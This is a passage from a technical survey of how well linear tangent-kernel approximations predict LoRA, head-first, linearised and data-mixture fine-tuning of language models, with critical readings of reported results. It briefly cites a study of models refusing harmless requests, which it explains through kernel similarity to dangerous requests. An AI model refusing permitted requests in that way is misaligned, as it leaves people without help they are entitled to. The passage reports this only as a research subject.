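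As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the bound becomes $4\beta\ell^2\rho^2 t^2$. A penalty therefore makes the bound grow in proportion to the training time instead of its square, which helps if the model is strongly curved but makes the bound worse if the model is nearly linear. Comparing the fine-tuned model with a linearised model under the same penalty would remove this problem.

Both bounds require $\ell$ and $\beta$ to hold at all parameter values reached during fine-tuning. Afzal and colleagues tried to check the smoothness of RoBERTa near its starting point, but they compared the outputs for two different texts under the same parameters. The constant $\ell$ concerns the same text under different parameters, so their measurement doesn't test the assumption.

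### What the penalty did to RoBERTa

Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They used cross-entropy and AdamW, which the theorems don't cover.

| $\lambda$ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
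| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.15 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.24 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.44 | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3 |

The penalty reliably shortened the distance and, up to $\lambda = 10$, barely reduced accuracy. On CoLA, $\lambda = 10$ cut the distance by 64% and the gap by 24%. Raising $\lambda$ to 50 narrowed the gap only slightly more and lowered accuracy by five points.

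On SST-2, a weak penalty widened the gap it was meant to narrow. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 shortened the distance from the pretrained weights by more than a third, but the gap grew from 2.791 to 3.397. The gap fell below its unpenalised value only at $\lambda = 5$.

The gap also shrank much less than curvature alone would predict. At any given point, the error of a linearisation should fall roughly with the square of the distance. On CoLA, this would shrink the gap twelvefold between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 50$, but it fell by only 28%. Most of the gap probably has another source. An obvious candidate is the penalty, which constrains the real model but not the linearised one in the proof.

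Even at its smallest, the gap is large for anyone who wants to predict individual answers. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linearised models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.540 without the penalty and 0.320 at $\lambda = 50$. A divergence of 0.32 is about what results if one model gives an answer a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.61. The experiment shows that a developer can easily keep LoRA near its starting point, but not that the fine-tuned model then closely follows a linearised one.

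### The condition number as a forecast

If fine-tuning is nearly linear, properties of the kernel before training should reveal something about the result. Afzal and colleagues propose the kernel's condition number,

$$\frac{s_{\max} + \sigma}{s_{\min} + \sigma}$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues and $\sigma$ is a small constant, set to 0.0001. A high value means that the model learns some combinations of examples very slowly, as with the near-duplicates. They compute the kernel from just 32 random training examples. On Yelp, a set of business reviews, this took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

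The theorem behind the proposal places the training loss of kernel regression between two limits:

$$\left( \frac{\sigma \lVert Y \rVert}{\sigma + s_{\max}} \right)^2 \le \mathcal{R} \le \left( \frac{\sigma \lVert Y \rVert}{\sigma + s_{\min}} \right)^2$$

This gives little support for using the condition number. Afzal and colleagues found that $s_{\min}$ was almost always close to zero, which makes the upper limit about $\lVert Y \rVert^2$, the loss of a model that always outputs zero. The condition number then depends almost entirely on $s_{\max}$. But a larger $s_{\max}$ reduces the lower limit, so if anything it permits a better fit. The formula also leaves out the pretrained model's predictions and covers only the training examples.

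The forecast could still work in practice. For each of four tasks, Afzal and colleagues trained LoRA on four different selections of attention matrices and layers:

| Task | Condition numbers | Accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.15 to 73.44 |
| SST-2 | 451 to 6,792 | 82.68 to 83.60 |
| Yelp | 39 to 4,167 | 88.20 to 88.24 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 10 to 5,899 | 89.49 to 89.56 |

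On SST-2, accuracy rose as the condition number fell, as predicted. On Yelp, however, the selection with the highest condition number had the highest accuracy, and on IMDb the selection with the lowest condition number tied for the lowest accuracy. More importantly, accuracy hardly varied between selections. On IMDb, it varied by 0.07 points while the condition number varied by a factor of 600.

Afzal and colleagues reply that $\sigma$ should change with the number and kind of trained parameters, so a fair test would compare tasks using the same selection of parameters. They call the correlation perfect for the query and value matrices of layers 0 and 11. It is perfect for the loss on new examples but not for accuracy, because IMDb had both a higher condition number and a higher accuracy than Yelp. For the other three selections, the tasks are in the right order for accuracy but not for the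 loss.

With only four tasks, however, many other measures of difficulty might produce the same order. The comparison also doesn't help a developer choose which layers to train for a single task. Afzal and colleagues offer a rule for this choice, based on how much each candidate raises the largest eigenvalue. It picked layers 0 and 7 for CoLA, and layers 0, 5 and 11 for SST-2, which also had the lowest training loss among the candidates. But their theorem for the rule leaves an uncertainty factor at least as large as the condition number, which is often in the thousands.

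Two small models that write text from left to right gave mixed results:

| Model | Task | Condition number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CoLA | 83 | 71.0 |
| GPT-2 | IMDb | 36 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2 | Yelp | 35 | 87.6 |
| OPT-125M | SST-2 | 910 | 64.8 |
| OPT-125M | CoLA | 720 | 69.1 |
| OPT-125M | Yelp | 310 | 82.1 |
| OPT-125M | IMDb | 210 | 70.0 |

The order is right for GPT-2, but the difference between 36 and 35 is too small to be meaningful. When Afzal and colleagues repeated one kernel calculation with five random samples of examples, the condition number ranged from 26 to 37. For OPT-125M, the condition number was lowest on IMDb, but the model scored 12 points lower there than on Yelp.

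### Training the output head first

A penalty holds the whole model back, but a developer can also prepare it so that it has less reason to move. In head-first fine-tuning, one trains only the final layer, or head, on the frozen features and then trains everything. Tomihari and Sato analysed this method in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. Write the logits as $V\varphi(x) + b$, where $V$ is the head's weight matrix. The kernel is then

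$$K(x, x') = \big(\varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(x') + 1\big)\, I + V\, K_\varphi(x, x')\, V^\top$$

These are the kernel's diagonal and non-diagonal parts, with $K_\varphi$ for the tangent kernel of the features.

The size of $V$ matters because $V$ appears twice in the second part but only once in a step's effect on the features. If $V$ is ten times as large, a step with the same residual moves the features ten times as far but changes the logits through them a hundred times as much. The features therefore need to move only a tenth as far to produce a given change in the logits. Multiplying a network's output by a large number has the same effect. Training the head first also reduces the residual, so the method combines two of the known ways to produce lazy training.

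The head grows because larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. On CB, a small entailment task, head training raised the norm of RoBERTa-base's head from 0.95 to 24.8, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.96. The second part of the kernel grew about 520-fold, roughly in line with the square of the head's growth. During full training, the features then moved by 12.0, compared with 22.1 in ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, they moved by 4.7, compared with 21.6 in ordinary fine-tuning.

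Training the head first also improved accuracy on five of eight benchmark tasks, including from 92.4% to 94.5% on SST-2. It slightly lowered the score on two and left one unchanged. Kernel regression on CB improved from 79.8% to 86.3% when Tomihari and Sato computed the kernel after training the head, but the test set has fewer than 60 examples.

Head-first training can make a model more overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of predictions, was 64 percentage points with head-first training and 53 without. Dividing all the logits by a constant chosen on separate data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. Tomihari and Sato's theory treats fine-tuning as a single step with a fixed kernel, and they acknowledge that this may miss much of what happens in a full run. They measured smaller feature changes with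 head-first training, which makes a stable kernel more plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Training the linearised model itself

The most direct way to force linearity is to replace the network with its linearisation and train that. A Jacobian–vector product computes the linear term $J_0(x)(\theta - \theta_0)$ without storing the full Jacobian $J_0$. This method needs no distance penalty, because the kernel of a linearised model never changes. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes it for models such as GPT-2.

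In a linearised model, the effects of separate weight changes on the output add up exactly. For the model $f = ab$ with $a = b = 1$, raising either parameter by 0.4 raises the output by 0.4, but raising both by 0.4 raises it by 0.96. The linearised version gives 0.8, the sum of the separate effects. A developer using a linearised model could therefore train two behaviours separately and choose later how much of each to use.

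*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) compares ordinary and linearised versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Erdogan trained one weight change for helpfulness and one for verbosity, using pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and measured accuracy as how often the model gave the preferred answer the higher average log-probability. With the helpfulness change alone, accuracy on helpfulness was 79.9% for the ordinary model and 78.5% for the linearised one. Adding the full verbosity change reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on helpfulness to 42.3%, while the linearised model's was 79.2%.

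The linearised model gained less on verbosity, though, rising from 30.5% to 36.5%, while the ordinary model rose from 27.9% to 46.1%. The two methods used different learning rates, so linearity may not explain the whole difference. These accuracies are more reliable than the study's scores for generated answers, where the same ordinary model scored 31.5 for helpfulness in one series of tests and 50.5 in another.

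For T5-base, the benefit of linearity was smaller. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) added together weight changes from six entailment tasks. The combined model averaged 76.9% accuracy with linearised training and 75.7% with ordinary training, while separate ordinary models averaged 85.9%. The linearised combination kept 92.8% of the accuracy of separate models, and the ordinary one kept 87.7%. If these last two figures are each relative to separate models trained in the same way, the separate linearised models averaged about 83%, so linearity lowered accuracy by about three points on average before any merging.

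Linearised training is also slower and needs more memory. Erdogan's runs took 3.5 hours instead of 2.5, and Porrello and colleagues measured peak memory use of 11.5 gigabytes instead of 8.5. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization*, estimate that training and using a linearised model usually takes two to three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. They reduce the computation by linearising only the LoRA matrices. A linearised LoRA can learn only through $B$, because the gradient for $A$ is zero at the start.

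Linearised training may lose less accuracy in larger models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, in which ordinary fine-tuning was consistently the most accurate method but its lead over linearised training shrank as the models grew. However, ordinary fine-tuning can still be far from linear in a large model. Nguyen and colleagues found this in supervised language models, including one with 8 billion parameters.

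## Predicting the result of fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks

A linear approximation may be accurate enough to choose between training sets even if it is too rough to predict individual answers. Suppose a developer wants a model to do well on one target task and has $n$ other datasets that might help. Each dataset can be included or left out, so there are $2^n$ possible training mixtures. For 38 datasets this is about 275 billion, and testing each one normally takes a full fine-tuning run.

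Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* that the best mixture is also hard to guess. They divided Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers generated by GPT-3, into 38 tasks by the verb in the instruction, such as "edit" or "describe", and fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B with LoRA. On 18 of the tasks, the model did better when trained on that task alone than when they added another. For "arrange", they combined tasks that had each lowered the loss on their own, but the loss began to rise after they added the first one or two. Comparing gradients directly was little help, because the cosine similarity between two tasks' average gradients had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after training on both.

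### How GradEx replaces training with regression

Li and colleagues' algorithm, GradEx, fine-tunes the model once on all the datasets together and uses the result, $\theta^*$, as the base for every later calculation. At $\theta^*$, it computes the output $h_i$ for each training example $i$ and the gradient $g_i$ of that output. The output is the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, so the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-h_i})$. For a written answer, GradEx treats each token as a separate classification and averages the gradients over the positions.

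Each gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, about 2.65 million for LoRA on the small model FLAN-T5-Base. GradEx shortens it to 100 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, $\tilde g_i = P^\top g_i$. To predict the result of training on a subset $S$ with $n_S$ examples, it then finds the 100 numbers $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n_S} \sum_{i \in S} \log\left(1 + e^{-(h_i + \tilde g_i \cdot w)}\right)$$

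This is logistic regression with the shortened gradients as features. Finally, GradEx maps the solution back to a full set of parameters, $\hat\theta_S = \theta^* + Pw$, and scores this predicted model on the target task's validation data.

Since $\tilde g_i \cdot w = g_i \cdot Pw$, the regression trains the linearised model with parameter changes restricted to the form $Pw$. Like LoRA's random matrices, the projection roughly preserves inner products, so the regression uses approximately the same tangent kernel as the full linearised model. Projecting to 100 dimensions typically changes the cosine between two gradients by 0.1 or slightly more, but adding dimensions barely reduced the error on FLAN-T5-Base. The regression has no closed-form solution because its loss is cross-entropy, but with 100 unknowns it takes less than two seconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the computation goes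 into the gradients, which GradEx computes only once.

Real fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model and uses only the chosen datasets. The estimate starts from $\theta^*$, which was trained on all the datasets, including those that the subset leaves out, so the excluded data may affect the estimate.

### Searching for a good mixture

Estimating the loss for all 275 billion mixtures would take too long, even at two seconds each, so Li and colleagues combine GradEx with two standard search methods. Forward selection starts with no extra datasets and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the estimated loss most. The random ensemble scores many random subsets, gives each dataset the average estimated loss of the subsets that contain it, and keeps the datasets with the lowest averages. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, the searches took 117 and 120 GPU-hours, which was 17.6 and 43.3 times less computation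 than the same searches with real fine-tuning.

They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected data. In one experiment, they chose from more than 1,700 instruction tasks to make TinyLlama less toxic and more truthful. The results were within 1% of those from searches with real fine-tuning, using less than 0.5% of the computation. Forward selection with GradEx also did 8% better than training on everything, and 3.8% better than three existing selection methods, including LESS, which compares gradients directly. In a second experiment, they chose among 100 groups of worked-out reasoning examples for FLAN-T5-Base, and the advantage over the existing methods was 2.4%.

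### How far from the base the approximation holds

Across twelve models, Li and colleagues report output errors between about 0.00003 and 0.007. Each figure is an average of

$$\left( \frac{\text{actual output} - \text{predicted output}}{\text{actual output}} \right)^2$$

Squaring makes small errors look smaller, so a reported error of 0.005, or 0.5%, means that the prediction is typically off by about 7%.

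The formula also divides by the output itself rather than by the change in the output. Suppose fine-tuning raises an answer's log-odds from 5.0 to 5.2. A method that predicts no change misses the entire effect of training, but its error is only 0.0015. A small error is therefore weak evidence that the approximation captures the effect of fine-tuning.

The error also depends on how far training moves the parameters. Li and colleagues measure this distance as a percentage of the length of the whole parameter vector. It averaged up to 0.25% for full fine-tuning and 0.19% for LoRA. For two models, they compared the pretrained base with one trained on all tasks. Taking square roots of their figures gives these typical errors:

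| Model | Base | Error at 0.10% | Error at 0.20% | Error at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Pretrained | 3.2% | 5.5% | 20% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Trained on all tasks | 1.7% | 3.2% | 7% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Pretrained | 4.5% | 1.7% | 26% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Trained on all tasks | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7% |

From the pretrained base, the error rose nearly fourfold for GPT-Neo and fifteenfold for TinyLlama as the distance increased from 0.20% to 0.25%. If the error grew with the square of the distance, it would have risen by only 56%. The approximation can therefore fail quite suddenly, at a distance that full fine-tuning may reach. Training on all the tasks first makes the failure less severe.

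*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) skips this first stage and uses the pretrained model as the base. In its LoRA runs, the weights of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters moved by only 0.12% to 0.16% on average. At 0.25%, assuming the same definition of error, the approximated output was typically off by 7% for Llama-3.2-1B and 15% for Llama-2-13B. The error for Llama-3.1-8B is only about 2%, but all five LoRA results for that model match the 2024 results for Llama-3-8B after all-task training, including the standard deviations, so they may not be a separate measurement.

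### Interactions between tasks

Once GradEx has estimated the loss for some subsets of tasks, a surrogate model can predict the loss for other subsets. A surrogate is a simple function that takes a list of included tasks and returns a predicted loss. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses surrogates to estimate how the target loss would change if training left out a given task.

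A linear surrogate gives each task a fixed coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the tasks in the mixture, so it can't represent tasks that help only in combination. Suppose the target loss is 1.0 with neither of two tasks, 1.0 with either one alone, and 0.4 with both. The best linear fit gives each task a coefficient of −0.3 and predicts losses of 1.15 with neither task, 0.85 with one and 0.55 with both. It therefore wrongly predicts that either task alone lowers the loss.

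If tasks don't interact, a linear surrogate is enough. Zhang, Duan and Zhang prove that its coefficients then approximately equal the influence-function estimates. They checked this with logistic regression on a small breast cancer dataset. The coefficients and the influence-function estimates each had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the effect of removing one training example and retraining.

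Their alternative for interacting tasks is a kernel surrogate, which predicts the loss of a new subset from its similarity to the subsets already scored:

$$\hat F(S) = \sum_j c_j\, k(S, S_j), \qquad k(S, S') = e^{-\gamma D(S, S')}$$

Here $D$ is the number of tasks in exactly one of the two subsets, $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as $D$ grows, and ridge regression determines the weights $c_j$. Without the ridge penalty, a surrogate fitted to all four losses in the example reproduces them exactly. This kernel compares two sets of tasks, while the tangent kernel compares two examples. The method uses both because it fits the kernel surrogate to losses that GradEx estimates from gradient features.

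To test the surrogates, Zhang, Duan and Zhang compared their predicted rankings of subsets with the actual rankings:

| Setting | Rank correlation, linear surrogate | Rank correlation, kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic formula modulo 97 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| SST-2 film reviews, examples in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip puzzles, examples in the prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
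| Robot-control tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel surrogate did better in every setting, although for addition its standard deviation over five runs was 0.12, as large as the improvement. The arithmetic experiments trained a two-layer transformer. As training with ordinary SGD continued and the loss surface became more sharply curved, the linear surrogate's rank correlation for the quadratic formula fell to 0.01. The correlation stayed fairly steady with two training methods that limit curvature, and the kernel surrogate remained accurate with all three methods.

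None of these experiments involves fine-tuning a language model on different mixtures. Two use a language model, Qwen3-8B, but only for in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model's weights stay fixed. In these two experiments, the "tasks" are 50 candidate examples, and each subset is four of them placed in a prompt. In the coin-flip puzzles, people do or don't turn over a coin, and the model has to answer whether it is still heads up.

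### The errors on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters

Zhang, Duan and Zhang also report how accurate the first-order approximation was on four larger models:

| Model | Error on SST-2 | Error on coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

They present these figures next to a formula for changes in the weights, but their SST-2 and coin-flip experiments expand the output in the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. The approximation starts from one prompt and predicts the output for another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, define the error in this setting as the squared relative error of the output, which is a logit in two-way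 classification. DeepSeek-LLM-7B's errors of 0.0076 and 0.0065 therefore mean its predictions are typically off by 9% and 8%. CodeLlama-34B's are off by about 3% on both tasks.

The approximation error also grows with distance when the prompt changes. In the 2025 experiments on SST-2, the squared error for DeepSeek-7B rose from 0.0021 when prompt embeddings differed from the starting prompt's by 15–20% to 0.014 when they differed by 35–40%. For CodeLlama-34B, it rose from 0.0006 to 0.003. These results suggest that larger models respond more linearly to small prompt changes, but they don't measure how linearly a 34-billion-parameter model responds to fine-tuning.

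### Estimating the effect of training order

The order of the training data also affects the result, and the number of possible orders grows even faster than the number of subsets. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* applies a Taylor approximation to each step of a training run. The method first trains the model in one reference order and saves its parameters $\theta_t$ before every step $t$. Let $\gamma_t$ be the unknown parameters in a new order, $B$ the batch that comes next in that order, and $-\eta\,\Gamma(\theta, B)$ the step that Adam takes from parameters $\theta$. The method estimates the new run step by step:

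$$\gamma_{t+1} \approx \gamma_t - \eta\left[\Gamma(\theta_t, B) + \nabla_\theta \Gamma(\theta_t, B)\,(\gamma_t - \theta_t)\right]$$

This is a first-order expansion of the update, so it already contains second derivatives of the loss. The second-order version adds a term in $(\gamma_t - \theta_t)^2$, which requires third derivatives. Computing these exactly would take far too much computation, so the researchers instead divide the change in each gradient entry between successive checkpoints by the change in the matching parameter. This treats the change in each gradient entry as if only the matching parameter had caused it.

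They tested the method on a language model with 636 million parameters, which they trained on Wikipedia text for one epoch. This training moves the model much further from its starting point than fine-tuning does. For each number of batches, they trained the model on the data in ten random orders and measured the average error in the estimated final perplexity. For comparison, they guessed the perplexity at random between the lowest and highest true values.

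| Batches | First-order | Second-order | Change from the second-order term | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0165 | 0.0085 | −48% | 0.0205 |
| 16 | 0.0649 | 0.0703 | +8% | 0.0917 |
| 32 | 0.0290 | 0.0193 | −33% | 0.0373 |
| 64 | 0.0445 | 0.0319 | −28% | 0.0644 |
| 128 | 0.0372 | 0.0284 | −24% | 0.0575 |
| 256 | 0.0205 | 0.0368 | +80% | 0.0471 |

The second-order term reduced the error in four of the six cases, almost halving it for 8 batches. It increased the error slightly for 16 batches and by 80% for 256. An extra Taylor term helps only while the displacement is small enough and the derivatives are accurate, and both conditions become harder to meet over a long run.

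Random guessing is a weak baseline. If the true perplexities are spread evenly, always guessing the middle of the range gives an error a quarter lower. The first-order method improved on random guessing by only 20% for 8 batches and 22% for 32, so in those cases it may have been no better than a constant guess. The second-order method cut the error by about half or more for 8, 64 and 128 batches. Once the researchers had saved the necessary terms, they could estimate results for new orders up to 132.6 times faster than by retraining.

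### Whether small errors give the right ranking

Choosing a mixture depends on how the candidates' losses compare, so the ranking is still correct if every estimated loss is 5% too high. But independent errors can easily reverse the order of two mixtures with true losses of 1.00 and 1.01 if the errors are typically 1.7%. GradEx's loss estimates for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca had errors of this size, with a squared relative error of 0.00029.

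Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test for fine-tuning. They estimated the accuracy of Llama models after training on 50 random subsets of three language tasks, then fine-tuned the models on the same subsets. With gradients shortened to 400 numbers, the estimates were off by less than 5%, but the correlation between estimated and actual results was at most 0.6. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, the estimates explain at most 36% of the variation between subsets. For in-context learning, Zhang, Duan and Zhang report an average output error of 0.51%, but when the kernel surrogate ranked prompts for Qwen3-8B, its rank correlation was only 0.37 on SST-2 and 0.54 on coin flips. Part of that shortfall must come from the surrogate itself, which learned from 80 subsets when there are 230,300 ways to choose four examples from 50.

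GradEx's selections can still be good because they don't depend on ranking every subset correctly. The random ensemble uses 1,000 subsets that each contain 75% of the tasks, so each task's score averages about 750 estimates. Averaging largely cancels independent errors, but not errors that always favour the same task. Some differences are also large enough for a rough estimate to detect. Li and colleagues (2024) taught GPT-2 to add five-digit numbers using 20 groups of examples, ten of which had random digits as answers. The ensemble scores separated the good groups from the bad ones more clearly than direct comparisons of gradients did. The estimates are more reliable for discarding poor data than for choosing between two good mixtures, which a developer would still have to compare by fine-tuning on both.

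Li and colleagues (2025) used their estimates to sort ten tasks into groups, trained a separate LoRA for each group and combined the outputs. For Llama-3-8B, this gave an average accuracy only 0.8 percentage points higher than the simpler method of grouping the tasks by the similarity of their gradients.

A method with larger errors can even lead to a better choice. In the experiments on training order, the researchers also used their estimates to search for the order with the lowest perplexity, then trained the model in that order. With 256 batches, the second-order estimates were much less accurate than the first-order ones on the ten random orders. But the model trained in the order found using second-order estimates had a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.338 using first-order estimates and 1.370 for a random order.

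## How answers outside the training set change while Pythia and Qwen are tuned

GradEx and similar methods estimate the final result of a training run, usually as one loss or accuracy figure per task. Ren and Sutherland instead tracked individual answers throughout the run, including many that the model never trained on. They wanted to see whether applying the one-step formula repeatedly can explain how these answers change.

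### Tracking fourteen kinds of answer

The fine-tuning experiments used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. The training data were 5,000 random examples from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, which pair each prompt with a preferred and a less preferred answer. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred answers.

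With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible answers of 50 tokens, so nobody can track them all. Ren and Sutherland picked 500 of the training prompts and prepared 14 kinds of answer to each. Every 25 updates, or 100 training examples, they measured the log-probability of each answer after its prompt and averaged the results over the 500 prompts. The main curves had much the same shape in all the models:

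| Answer placed after the prompt | Log-probability during supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer, which the model trains on | Rises throughout |
| A rephrasing of the preferred answer by GPT-4 | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The less preferred answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A preferred answer to a question from the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
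| The preferred answer to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| The words of the preferred answer in random order | Falls throughout |

One of the unrelated sentences, "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon," briefly became more likely as a reply to a question about cigarette smells, although the training data contained nothing like it.

### Why an answer can rise and then fall

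Ren and Sutherland explain the curves by two opposing effects of training on the preferred answer. It pulls up the probability of similar answers through the kernel, just as training on a 4 raised the probability of "4" for a 9. It also pushes down the probability of every other answer, because the probabilities must sum to one. For a rephrasing, the pull is stronger at first. As the model learns the preferred answer, the residual shrinks, which weakens the pull until the push is stronger. Scrambled text has so little in common with the preferred answer that, on their account, it gets almost no pull and its probability only falls.

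Competition between tokens, whose probabilities sum to one at every position, pushes other answers down. Competition between whole answers can't explain the push. In one run, the average log-probability of the preferred answers rose from −130 to −90, but an answer at −90 still has a probability of only about $10^{-39}$, so its rise takes practically nothing away from other answers.

A two-word answer shows how this produces a rise and a fall. Suppose a model trains on "Use vinegar" as the answer to a question about cleaning a kettle, and we watch "Use lemon". At the start, "Use" has a probability of 0.1 as the first word, and "vinegar" and "lemon" each have 0.5 as the second. Treat each position as a choice between two options with its own fixed kernel value $k$. The earlier solution for cross-entropy training with two answers then gives both paths:

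| Training time $\eta k t$ | Probability of "Use" | Probability of "lemon" after "Use" | Log-probability of "Use vinegar" | Log-probability of "Use lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.39 | −2.07 | −2.52 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −1.01 | −2.08 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | −0.26 | −2.44 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −3.40 |

"Use lemon" becomes more likely while the model is learning to begin with "Use", then less likely as the model learns to follow it with "vinegar". The increase from the shared word shrinks with the square of the gap between the probability of "Use" and 1. Late in training, the decrease from "lemon" shrinks only in proportion to the same gap for "vinegar", so it lasts longer. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's claim that the pull weakens first, and doesn't require the kernel to change.

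The paper's explanation for the falling probability of scrambled text fits the formula less well. The kernel multiplies the whole residual, including the entries that push tokens down. If the kernel between two examples were zero, the predicted first-order change would be zero, not negative. The steady fall therefore suggests that the kernel between scrambled text and the training answers is not negligible. A likelier reason for the fall is that fine-tuning on well-formed answers makes ordinary next words more probable after almost any text, and the next word in a scrambled sentence is rarely ordinary.

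### Checks with rephrasings and other prompts

A falling curve could mean that the model is drifting away from its starting point, so Ren and Sutherland also tracked, as a baseline, the answer each model had written before fine-tuning. That answer's log-probability fell too. The log-probability of rephrasings of the preferred answer fell more slowly, while that of rephrasings of the less preferred answer fell at about the same rate as the baseline. The pattern reversed when they trained a model on the less preferred answers instead. This is good evidence for the pull, because the tracked texts were the same and only the training answers differed.

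They also repeated the measurements with test-set prompts, so that neither the prompts nor the answers had appeared in training. This changed the curve for the preferred answer most, the curve for answers to other questions less, and the curves for rephrasings least. The order is roughly what the account predicts, since the model had trained directly on the preferred answers but never on their rephrasings.

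The evidence on whether similarity in format or in meaning matters more is weaker. Rephrasings that kept the preferred answer's format but changed its meaning were usually more probable than those that kept its meaning but changed the wording. Ren and Sutherland see this as a sign that format may influence supervised fine-tuning more than meaning does. But a short, plain sentence can have a higher log-probability even before training, so the change in each answer's log-probability would be a better measure of the effect of fine-tuning.

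### Answers to the wrong question

The preferred answer to question B, placed after question A, became more likely throughout training. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to two effects. Training on A's own answer slightly raises the log-probability of B's answer, because both are helpful replies in a similar style. Training on question B raises it more, because the model learns that same answer, although after a different prompt. Together, these effects outweigh the push-down.

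They hypothesize that this explains one kind of hallucination. In Ren's example, a model is asked for code to calculate an F1 score and calls a scikit-learn function named "fscore". The function doesn't exist, but informal discussions of F1 scores use the name. Since the pull should be strongest between similar prompts, Ren suggests that more explicit prompts might reduce such errors.

However, the rising curve doesn't show that the model has become more likely to give B's answer to A. Under teacher forcing, each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens of the tracked answer. The first seven words of B's answer strongly cue the eighth, whichever question came before them. Training on B will therefore raise the probabilities of most later tokens, and the total can go up even if the model has become less likely to start B's answer after A. Measuring the first few tokens separately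 would distinguish these cases, as would counting how often the models answered A with B's answer.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracks only the first token of a reply. This suits its subject, the refusal of harmless requests, because the opening often settles whether the model refuses. If training on a dangerous request makes the model more likely to begin with "Sorry", the same may happen for a harmless request that has a large kernel value with the dangerous one. Similarly, training on a 4 can make the model more likely to label a 9 as a 4.

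### Preference tuning and the squeezing effect

Supervised fine-tuning only tells a model what to write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also tells it what not to write, by training on pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. With $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients of their log-probabilities, one DPO step changes an observed answer by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \approx \eta\,\beta\,(1 - a)\; g_o \cdot (g_+ - g_-)$$

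The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the training. The number $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the model gets better at separating the two answers than a frozen copy saved before DPO. Pairs that the model has already learned to separate therefore have less effect.

In Ren and Sutherland's preference-tuning experiments, the preferred answer became less likely after at most a brief rise, although one would expect it to become more likely. The rejected answer also became less likely, and the gap between the two widened. The rephrasings, the answers to other questions and the scrambled text fell too, much faster than in supervised fine-tuning with a similar learning rate. Since probabilities sum to one at every position, some other tokens must have become more likely.

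Ren and Sutherland trace this to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a step pushes the third down with $\eta k = 0.1$. Reversing the sign of the usual update changes the logits by

$$0.1 \times (0.80,\ 0.15,\ 0.05 - 1) = (0.08,\ 0.015,\ -0.095)$$

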